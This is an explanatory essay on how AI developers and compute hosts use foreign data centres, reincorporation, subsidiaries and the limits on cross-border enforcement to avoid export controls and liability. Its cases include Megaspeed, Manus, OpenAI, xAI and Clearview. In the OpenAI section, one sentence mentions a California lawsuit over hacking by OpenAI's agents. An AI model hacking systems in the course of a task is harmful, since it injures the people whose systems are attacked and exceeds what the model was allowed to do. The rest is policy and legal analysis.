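Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provided computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. Its internal records show about $13.3bn of deals in 2024 and 2025, many with Alibaba's Singapore unit, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). American officials suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China itself, which would be smuggling rather than renting. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell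 chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. Sending chips there without a licence would have been illegal all along.

### The American rule of November 2026

The United States moved to close the gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule that, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions. A year earlier, Senator McCormick, who sponsored a bill on the subject, had argued that the bureau had "no authority to require a license" for remote access (Senator McCormick's office, 2025). The bureau instead regulated the chips according to their intended use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it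 knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Because the rule covers ultimate parents, a Chinese company can no longer avoid the restrictions by renting through a Malaysian shell company.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2023, has a score of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A Blackwell chip's score is more than twice as high. INF Tech's cluster would exceed the limit about seven times over, and ByteDance's about a hundred times. A small start-up could still rent a few hundred older chips.

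Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, and that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The threat of restrictions is a direct attempt to stop a race to the bottom by penalising governments that host the business.

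Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". It is too early to know how many will comply. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so the companies' past conduct may yet be disputed.

Congress could strengthen the legal basis for the bureau's powers. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The act would let the bureau control remote access itself, but the Senate had not yet passed it when the new rule came out. The think tank IAPS supports the idea, but its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.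 EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against unilateral American controls.

### American developers in the Gulf

American developers can buy the chips at home, so they have had other reasons to build abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that was to be the first part of a five-gigawatt campus. The Emirati company G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would run it. Huang and Lin note that in the same period Nvidia announced deals to sell hundreds of thousands of chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

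Energy and money explain the Gulf projects well enough. The Gulf states have plenty of power and land, and state funds willing to pay for data centres. No developer is known to have given liability as a reason for renting computing power there or in South-East Asia.

Avoiding liability would be a poor reason for OpenAI to run models in the Gulf, because it is an American company with most of its assets in the United States. If a model running in Abu Dhabi injures someone in Ohio, the victim can sue at home, and an American court can order OpenAI to produce records it controls abroad. The victim's chance of collecting damages barely changes. It could fall if a local partner with few assets elsewhere ran the model and signed the contracts with users, but this would be due to the choice of company rather than the location of the computers.

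Washington also has leverage over these data centres because it controls exports of the chips they use. Sales to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have required a licence since 2023. In 2024 BIS created a scheme to approve trusted foreign data centres in advance, described in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. These conditions are meant to keep chips away from China and bring investment to America. Washington could also have used its leverage to ask for safety testing or insurance for victims, but the published terms include neither.

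In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil that follow a foreign state's law. Estonia already keeps backup copies of government records in Luxembourg under a treaty that gives them protections similar to an embassy's. The Saudi draft would also cover private business. A foreign government could have a data centre for its own use, or a company could run one under an agreement between that government and Saudi Arabia. A cloud company could also host its customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, whose courts could issue orders about the data.

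Putting a data centre under another state's law could in principle help victims. If a data centre in Riyadh were subject to German law, a German court could obtain evidence from it more easily. It could also make arbitrage easier, since a company could change which law applied by choosing from a list of approved states, without moving its servers. But the draft deals mainly with who controls the data and who may demand access to it. Like moving the training abroad, the arrangement would do little to weaken an injured user's claim.

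### What a hosting region changes

Most developers that rent computers from the big cloud companies can choose a region, such as Frankfurt or Singapore, and keep their storage and processing there. This choice has legal effects. It can determine which country's copyright law covers copying for training, as Stability AI's use of Amazon's computers abroad did. Keeping personal data in the EU avoids some of the GDPR's conditions on sending it elsewhere. Local police can also seize servers located in their jurisdiction.

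The setting has much less effect on the developer's other duties. The GDPR applies to a company that offers services to people in the EU even if it processes all their data in Texas. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, allows American authorities with a valid order to demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored in Frankfurt. Some cloud services send requests for AI models to whichever region has spare capacity unless the customer chooses a restricted option, so customers also need to check which option they have bought.

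Governments can often reach the cloud company more easily than the developer. A large cloud company has subsidiaries, staff, buildings and bank accounts in dozens of countries, and it can switch off a model, including a Chinese open-weight one, without the developer's help. Even a host outside a government's territory may give way if it depends on that government for supplies. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported on 3 December that the data-centre company DayOne had cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit after a US trade blacklisting.

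A host can be easy to reach without being liable. EU law, for instance, generally protects hosts from liability for illegal material their customers store until the hosts know about it. A victim is therefore more likely to get an order to stop serving a model than to get compensation from the host.

### Should cloud companies have to check their customers?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises proposals by Egan, Heim and others for cloud companies to verify who their large customers are, as banks must, keep records of what those customers rent and cut off those who break the rules. The American rule already requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud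 companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

For large training runs, the cost of investigating a customer's owners looks small. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, a customer renting 760 H100s all year pays about $13m, and even a $50,000 investigation would add less than 0.4%. Only a limited number of customers rent on that scale. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) still predicts significant disruption, because cloud companies have built their compliance systems on the understanding, held for nearly twenty years, that renting out computing power is not an export.

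Checking how people use finished models is much harder. Ansari notes that a cloud company would have to monitor huge numbers of small, automated requests, and that doing so intrudes on users' privacy. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids these checks. Ansari assessed twenty ways of governing models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

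A host may also care more about keeping a customer than following the rules. The Malaysian data centre suggested the local entity to its Chinese client. If a host earns $20m from a forbidden customer and has a 10% chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $200m to deter it. A host with $100m of assets could not pay that much, which is another example of the judgment-proof problem. The threat to cut off future chips works better on a company like Aolani, whose planned expansion is worth many times what it owns.

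That threat also limits customers' ability to avoid identity checks by changing countries. If a single country imposed the checks on its own data centres, customers who disliked them could rent in a neighbouring country. But the American rule covers data centres everywhere, so moving from Malaysia to another country gains nothing as long as the chips are American. Customers can still turn to hosts that use Chinese chips, which are less efficient and in shorter supply but outside Washington's control. Stricter checks give customers more reason to do so, and victims would also find those hosts harder to reach.

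On balance, there is a strong case for requiring hosts to check identities and keep records for large rentals, but a weak one for having them monitor every request. The existing American requirements, however, serve export control, and the information goes to the government. The records would help a victim prove who trained a model, and where, only if a court could order the host to hand them over.

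## Moving the company: Manus, OpenAI and xAI

A developer can also move the company without moving its computers. The law of the country or American state where a company is incorporated governs its internal affairs, which include how shareholders vote, what duties directors owe the company, and who may sue directors who breach them. Courts there can also hear almost any claim against the company, wherever the harm happened. In the United States, so can the courts of the state where the company has its headquarters.

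A court can decline to use that power. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, and victims sued in New York against Union Carbide, the American majority owner of the company that ran the plant. The American courts sent the case to India, on condition that Union Carbide accept the authority of the courts there.

Changing where a developer is incorporated, like moving its training, does little to weaken the claim of someone injured elsewhere, because a court where the injury happened can usually hear the case if the developer serves customers there, and will usually apply its own law. But a foreign subsidiary can change which regulator supervises the company, as OpenAI's did in Ireland.

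### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. According to a history published by the legal directory Chambers, engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 built the early version. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect, followed around 2023, and the product launched in March 2025. That spring Manus raised $75m in a round led by the American fund Benchmark, and in mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

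The move let Manus avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). This was jurisdictional arbitrage, but the rules Manus avoided did not concern liability for harm. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at between $2bn and $2.5bn. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said Manus would shut down its operations in China.

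China's commerce ministry announced in January that it would assess the deal. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both were based in Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

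### How Chinese law reached a sale between foreign companies

The order is one sentence long and gives no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny infers the order's basis from the office that issued it, which runs security reviews of foreign investment under rules China introduced in 2021. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls this the first order under those rules to unwind a completed deal.

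Chambers reconstructs the legal reasoning roughly as follows. Chinese law covers foreign investment in China made "directly or indirectly", and the review rules extend to deals that give a foreigner control of key technologies. The order refers to the Manus "project", not to the Singapore company. The regulator could therefore treat the research in Beijing, the staff's departure and the sale to Meta as one continuous course of events. Under this reading, China's authority comes from the work done there, and the sale only prompted it to act. The test is hard to evade by setting up new companies, but founders cannot easily tell in advance how much connection to China would bring a deal under it.

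China's other laws would have been less useful. O'Melveny explains that export controls and data-transfer rules gave regulators no power to reverse a change of ownership, while a competition review would have been slow and would have required them to publish their reasons. The list of controlled technologies was also narrow at the time. Its entry on AI interfaces covered only technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages.

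Nobody can appeal a security review decision. But the law firm Withers notes that the rules set no specific penalty for failing to file for review, and that the most they allow is an order to restore the situation that existed before the deal. The NDRC could not seize shares in Singapore. The order probably worked because two founders were in China and could not leave, and because Meta still earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, even though China blocks its apps. The state would have had less leverage if the founders had declined the invitation to Beijing.

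The parties complied. Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, bought Manus back from Meta for $2bn, and the company began operating independently again under its founders on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Manus said it would delete user data generated since the sale. In August, 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* cited a report that China planned to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. By October, Manus had raised more than $500m in a new round. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars, says the company had reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China as a step towards a Hong Kong listing.

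Registering in a new country did not free Manus from a state that still had power over its founders. The order protected China's control of a technology and did not compensate anyone injured by Manus's agents. Private claimants cannot summon a chief executive and keep him in the country. A government could use similar pressure to enforce safety rules against a company that had left, if the people it needed still lived in the country, visited it or had something to lose there.

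### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, connects the draft to the Manus case and says that it would cover transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes of corporate control involving foreigners. It would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

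- training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- the model ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Agents have separate thresholds, such as being able to break a task into at least 20 steps with high accuracy. China would ban some exports outright, including models trained on the state's most sensitive data. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as by systems that write malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

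The draft does not cover foreign access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 荣 says the controls would therefore have little effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten but has published weights, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would get no exemption because it is closed and above the parameter limit.

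A developer that wanted to leave China could use the exemption by publishing a model's weights first, since its new company abroad could then use them like anyone else. It could not take its unpublished training methods or its next model this way. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that companies already have to register certain transfers while they wait for the final rules, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. The exemption is sensible as export control because a state cannot recall published weights, but the developer cannot recall them either, so favouring this form of release is awkward for safety.

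Under border rules that took effect in September, China can also bar citizens from leaving if they break technology-export rules and endanger industrial or technological security, according to the Associated Press's *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Founders who try to follow Manus to Singapore may therefore be prevented from leaving China.

### OpenAI and the two attorneys general

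When OpenAI wanted to change its legal form, Delaware and California used the opportunity to impose safety conditions. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity registered in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco, and later added a profit-making business under the charity's control. Attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so OpenAI needed both states to accept its plan to give investors ordinary shares in the business, which they did in October 2025. The business became a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company alongside shareholders' profits. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business and the power to appoint its directors.

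The attorneys general obtained several conditions on safety. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can demand safeguards and halt the release of a model. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

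On paper, these conditions let someone stop a dangerous release before anyone is hurt, which liability can't do. But an injured user can't sue to enforce them. At first, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of the people who could halt a release were also responsible for the company's commercial success.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of political resistance to the restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later announced that it had committed to staying. The discussions are evidence that the company disliked the state's power over its charity, but weak evidence that it wanted to escape claims for harm. Leaving would also have been a poor way to escape either. Delaware would have kept its role, and California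 would have had a say over any charitable assets leaving the state. Injured Californians could still have sued in California, and the state could probably still have brought the lawsuit it filed in November 2026 over hacking by OpenAI's agents.

### xAI in Nevada

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, registered in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of Delaware's public benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had dropped that status without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX had moved its registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla.

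In the pay case, a shareholder sued over what directors had approved, and the choice of state matters most in such suits. A Delaware company can protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, such as favouring their own interests over the company's. Nevada protects them from both unless the shareholder proves intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. A shareholder who thinks that directors ignored a safety risk and caused the company large losses therefore has a harder case in Nevada. Even in Delaware, the shareholder must usually show that the directors acted in bad faith.

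Losing benefit status made only a limited difference. xAI's directors no longer had to consider the company's effect on the public, but only shareholders, not members of the public, could have sued to enforce that duty. In Delaware, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company, or a smaller stake if it is listed.

Someone injured by an xAI product sues the company rather than its directors, so Nevada's rules on directors are no defence to the claim. Those rules could matter if xAI went bankrupt, because the injured person would then be one of its creditors, and Nevada also shields careless directors from creditors.

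The acquisition could matter more. A buyer that absorbs another company takes on its debts, including claims for past injuries. If the buyer keeps the company as a separate subsidiary, those debts normally stay with the subsidiary, and a victim can reach the parent's assets only if a court disregards the subsidiary's separate legal status or finds the parent itself at fault.

### When a parent pays for its subsidiary

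By default, courts hold each company in a group responsible only for its own debts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable just because it owns and controls a subsidiary. The parent is liable if it misused the subsidiary's separate legal status, most obviously to commit fraud, or if it ran the polluting plant itself.

Thin funding alone is often not enough to make an owner liable for a company's debts. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that splitting the business this way was not enough to make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. California's courts have been more willing to count inadequate funding against an owner who takes an active part in the business.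 American courts often decide the question under the law of the state where the subsidiary is registered, which is one way that the choice of where to incorporate can hurt an outsider. In Nevada, a claimant must show, among other things, that respecting the separation between owner and company would sanction fraud or promote a manifest injustice.

The legal separation between a parent company and its subsidiary can prevent victims from enforcing a judgment in another country. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), more than 200 people harmed by asbestos at a Texas factory had won a judgment against Cape, an English company that sold asbestos in America through a subsidiary. Cape had no assets in America, so the victims tried to enforce the judgment in England. The English Court of Appeal refused, holding that the subsidiary's presence in America did not count as Cape's and that a corporate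 group may lawfully arrange its business so that future liabilities fall on a company other than the parent.

English courts have since given victims another way to hold a parent company liable. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the same company had to compensate a subsidiary's former employee because it had taken on responsibility for health and safety there and knew more about the danger. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue an English parent over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The parent's liability depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the activity that did the harm.

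Suing a parent company for its own carelessness works well against AI developers. Suppose a parent trains a model and a subsidiary with $10m sells access to it abroad. The parent chose the training data and safeguards, so a victim can allege that the parent itself was careless, without asking the court to disregard the subsidiary's separate legal status. The subsidiary protects the parent mainly from claims about the subsidiary's own conduct, such as misleading advertising or a failure to handle complaints.

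Putting the whole business of developing models into the thinly funded company would work better. In the earlier example, a $1m precaution cuts the risk of a $100m harm from 2% to 0.5%. This calculation assumes that the company is strictly liable and every victim sues successfully. If the subsidiary has $10m and the parent cannot be made to pay, the precaution saves the group only $150,000 in expected liability. If there is a 20% chance that a court makes the parent pay in full, it saves $420,000, which is still less than the precaution costs. The chance would have to be above about 63% for the group to take the precaution.

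Moving a company's registration is, by itself, a weak way to escape safety liability, and Manus, OpenAI and xAI all had other reasons for what they did or considered. Using a subsidiary with few assets is a stronger way, especially for a small firm that adapts somebody else's model and has little to lose. Frontier developers are not well placed to do this, because training takes enormous amounts of money and investors want the company they own to hold the valuable models. They could come closer by keeping chips and cash in separate companies and renting the chips back, as some do for ordinary financial reasons.

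## Clearview AI: European fines on a company with no assets in Europe

Clearview AI has no assets in Europe for anyone to seize, so it has never needed a thinly funded subsidiary to protect it from European claims. The New York company runs a search engine for faces. Its software collects photographs from public websites and social media, converts each face into a set of numbers describing its features, and stores these with the picture and related data. A police officer can upload a photograph of an unknown person and get back the most similar faces, with information that may reveal the person's name. The database holds tens of billions of images, and Clearview sells access to clients in national security and law enforcement, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a ruling by a British appeal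 court.

The GDPR covers a company with no establishment in the EU if it offers goods or services to people there, or if its use of their data relates to monitoring their behaviour there. Regulators have relied on the monitoring condition in Clearview's case. Fortune (2024) reported that when France fined Clearview in 2022, its chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, replied that the company had no clients or premises in France and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. Because Clearview has no EU establishment, it has no single lead regulator, so each country could act separately.

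| Country | Decision | Amount | Order | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20m | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Italy | No payment reported |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5m | Stop collecting and delete data on UK residents | No, under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20m | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Greece | No payment reported |
| France | October 2022 | €20m | Stop collecting and delete data on people in France | No payment reported |
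| France | April 2023 | €5.2m | Further penalty for not showing that it had obeyed the first order | No payment reported |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data | No fine |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5m | Stop the violations or pay up to €5.1m more | No payment reported |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7m. The Greek fine began with a woman who asked to see the data Clearview held on her and, according to the complaint described by IAPP, did not get a proper answer. The Dutch regulator found that Clearview had no legal basis for using the data of people in the Netherlands (EDPB, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*). Clearview did not object to the decision and so lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. The Austrian privacy group noyb says the company ignores the European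 fines and bans.

### The British appeals

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5m in May 2022 and ordered it to delete its data on UK residents. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which first considered whether the ICO had authority over the company.

In October 2023 the tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had no jurisdiction over Clearview. It accepted that the law could reach an American company whose data helped others monitor people in Britain, but held that Clearview's work fell outside the subjects the law regulates because its clients were foreign governments. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* describes Clearview as having been found inside the law's territorial scope but outside its material scope.

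The Upper Tribunal reversed that result in October 2025. It made three main findings:

- **Foreign police work.** The law excludes activities that EU member states have reserved for themselves, such as their own national security. This does not extend to a private company because its customers are foreign police forces.
- **Monitoring behaviour.** A company can monitor people without anyone watching them. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing personal data is enough if someone may later use it to profile a person.
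- **Monitoring by customers.** The law also covers a company whose use of data relates to monitoring that somebody else carries out.

*The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, connects the case to the use of personal data for training AI models. The ruling is of limited help there because the tribunal tied monitoring to profiling individuals, which is the purpose of a face-search database but not usually of a language model. Regulators seldom need the monitoring argument against frontier developers, because these companies offer services to people in Europe and so come under the GDPR's other test.

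Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and the Court of Appeal listed the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports how Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator, describes the issues. By its account, Clearview loses if the judges find that the company itself monitors people in Britain, because it claims no state immunity for its own activities. If they find that only its customers do, they must decide whether that is enough for the law to apply and whether serving foreign states exempts the company.

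Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the company's survival after several such orders from EU regulators.

No judgment had been reported by early December. Even if the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law. The regulator would have spent well over four years establishing its power to make rules and to judge, and would still have no assets to seize. Slaughter and May notes that the ICO has avoided such costly appeals in more recent cases by settling.

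### American courts and foreign judgments

American courts do not normally collect foreign fines. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court explained that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes a wrong against the public rather than giving a remedy to an injured person. A GDPR fine punishes the company and goes to the state, so the regulator is unlikely to collect it in New York.

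A foreign award of damages has a much better chance. Most American states have adopted one of two model laws on the subject, from 1962 and 2005, and New York uses the later one. A court applying it works roughly as follows:

1. It checks that the judgment is for a sum of money and is final and enforceable in the country it came from. Taxes, fines and other penalties do not qualify.
2. It must refuse to enforce the judgment if the foreign legal system does not provide impartial courts and fair procedures, or if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant or the type of dispute.
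3. It may refuse for certain other reasons, including fraud, too little notice for the defendant to prepare, or a conflict with American public policy.
4. Otherwise it must recognise the judgment, without trying the case again. The claimant can then go after the defendant's assets as if an American court had awarded the money.

A victim of Clearview would find it hardest to show that the foreign court had jurisdiction over the company. Under the 2005 law, it is enough if, for example, the company had its headquarters in the foreign country, had agreed to that country's courts, had an office there whose business gave rise to the claim, or did more in the case than contest jurisdiction. Judges can accept other grounds. They often ask whether the company's own dealings with the country would be enough for jurisdiction under the US Constitution, and the victim's residence there is not enough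 by itself.

Suppose a Dutch court awards a woman €5,000 because Clearview scraped her photographs. The company has no Dutch office or customers and did not appear in court. To collect the money, she would have to persuade an American judge that scraping pictures of Dutch people connects Clearview to the Netherlands closely enough to give the Dutch court jurisdiction, and her lawyers would probably cost more than €5,000. If a chatbot with thousands of paying Dutch subscribers had injured her instead, she could show jurisdiction much more easily. A group claim could spread the legal costs.

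Foreign defamation judgments face an extra obstacle because the SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing them unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would also have lost under American law. The doctor whom a chatbot falsely called a convicted fraudster might meet that standard, but would have to argue about American free-speech law after winning at home.

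### The Hague Judgments Convention

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is meant to make civil judgments easier to enforce abroad. It has applied in the EU, except Denmark, since September 2023 and in the United Kingdom since July 2025. It covers only cases begun after it was in force in both the country that issued the judgment and the country asked to enforce it. As of 2025, the United States had signed but not ratified it, and China had not signed. Enforcing foreign judgments against developers in either country therefore depends on national law. Chinese courts can enforce a foreign judgment under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, and have enforced some American and English ones.

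American ratification would not have helped Europe collect from Clearview, because the convention covers civil and commercial matters, not administrative fines. It also excludes privacy, defamation and most intellectual-property disputes, which are among the most likely claims against AI companies. It includes claims for death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, but under the provision for these claims, the act that directly caused the harm must have taken place in the country whose court gave the judgment. If a model trained and run in California gives a patient in Lyon dangerous advice, the developer can argue that the act took place in California. The patient would then have to rely on another ground in the convention, such as a French branch of the developer whose activities led to the claim.

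### 4chan's lawsuit and the shield bills

Some Americans want stronger protection from foreign regulators than the rule on fines provides. In August 2025 the companies behind 4chan and Kiwi Farms, two American web forums, sued in federal court in Washington to stop Ofcom, the British regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, from applying the act to them. According to Katten, their arguments included that Ofcom had served its demands improperly by email and that the act violated American free-speech rights.

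Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign government, was immune from the suit. He wrote that the companies were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). By then Ofcom had fined 4chan £546,000, including £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children away from pornography.

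Ofcom won the case, but the judge gave it little hope of collecting the money. He left open whether an American court would enforce the penalties, but noted that American courts need not enforce foreign penal judgments and generally refuse to enforce those that violate the Constitution. 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), quotes these remarks in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* and predicts that American courts would be unreceptive to Ofcom. Byrne is an advocate, and the judge's remarks were not part of the court's decision, but they follow the long-standing rule on foreign penal judgments.

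Byrne also wrote the model for the GRANITE Act, a bill to shield Americans from what it calls foreign censorship. His version provided for damages of $10m per violation, according to Tech Policy Press, and sought to remove foreign regulators' immunity. Wyoming's version set damages at the greater of $1m or 10% of the defendant's American revenue and left immunity to federal law. The state's House passed it 46 to 12 in February 2026, but it has not become law. *The Diet GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) describes a milder version without the right to sue foreign censors. Byrne had sent it to New Hampshire legislators and hoped to discuss it with Wyoming's for 2027.

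*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reports that a federal GRANITE Act was before both houses of Congress in October 2026. The bill would stop all American courts from enforcing foreign judgments, fines or orders based on a censorship law. It would also lift foreign states' immunity so that a company could sue them, but the company could win only a declaration that the foreign decision is unenforceable. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) praises this limited remedy and compares the bill to the SPEECH Act.

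Such a law would change little for fines, which American courts already decline to collect, but it could matter more for damages. The bill defines censorship laws to include measures that restrict or penalise expression, and developers might argue that a chatbot's answers are expression. If courts agreed, a foreign victim could be unable to collect damages that American courts might enforce today. It is uncertain whether courts would accept that argument, especially for dangerous medical advice or instructions that cause physical injury.

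### Illinois: a stake instead of cash

Clearview's American victims could sue in courts able to reach its assets. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. Individuals can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one without proving further harm. R Street complains that this has encouraged opportunistic lawsuits. These damages also made small violations worth suing over, which they rarely have been under European privacy law.

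A federal court in Chicago combined lawsuits against Clearview from people across the United States. The company could not afford a conventional settlement, because 225,000 successful claims at $1,000 each would have equalled its entire estimated value of about $225m. In March 2025 the judge approved a settlement that gave the claimants an interest equal to 23% of the company, worth about $52m at that valuation. They are to be paid if Clearview goes public, is sold or is liquidated. A court-appointed official can instead demand 17% of its revenue over a set period.

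More than twenty state attorneys general objected, partly because the settlement did not require Clearview to change its conduct. The settlement also gave people whose photos Clearview had collected a reason to want the company to prosper. The claimants' stake might turn out to be worth very little, but there is no sign that Europe has received any of the money from its fines, which total about $112m at the October 2025 exchange rate, more than twice the stake's estimated value.

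The settlement also shows that the border was only one of Clearview's defences, since even American claimants with a good case faced the judgment-proof problem. If the European fines had been fully collectable, they would have taken about half the company's estimated value and left less for the Illinois claimants.

### Directors, prosecutors and customers

European authorities and campaigners have looked for people they can reach more easily than the company. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would look into holding Clearview's managers personally liable. According to Biometric Update, he argued that directors are liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so. No penalty against a director has been reported.

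In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Some GDPR violations are crimes under Austrian law and could lead to jail, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). No charges had been reported by early December 2026. A conviction would mainly threaten managers who travelled to Europe, and Clearview's managers can avoid Europe more easily than the founders of Manus could avoid China, because the founders were already in Beijing when China acted. A conviction might still matter to an executive who had family in Europe or wanted to work for a company that does business there.

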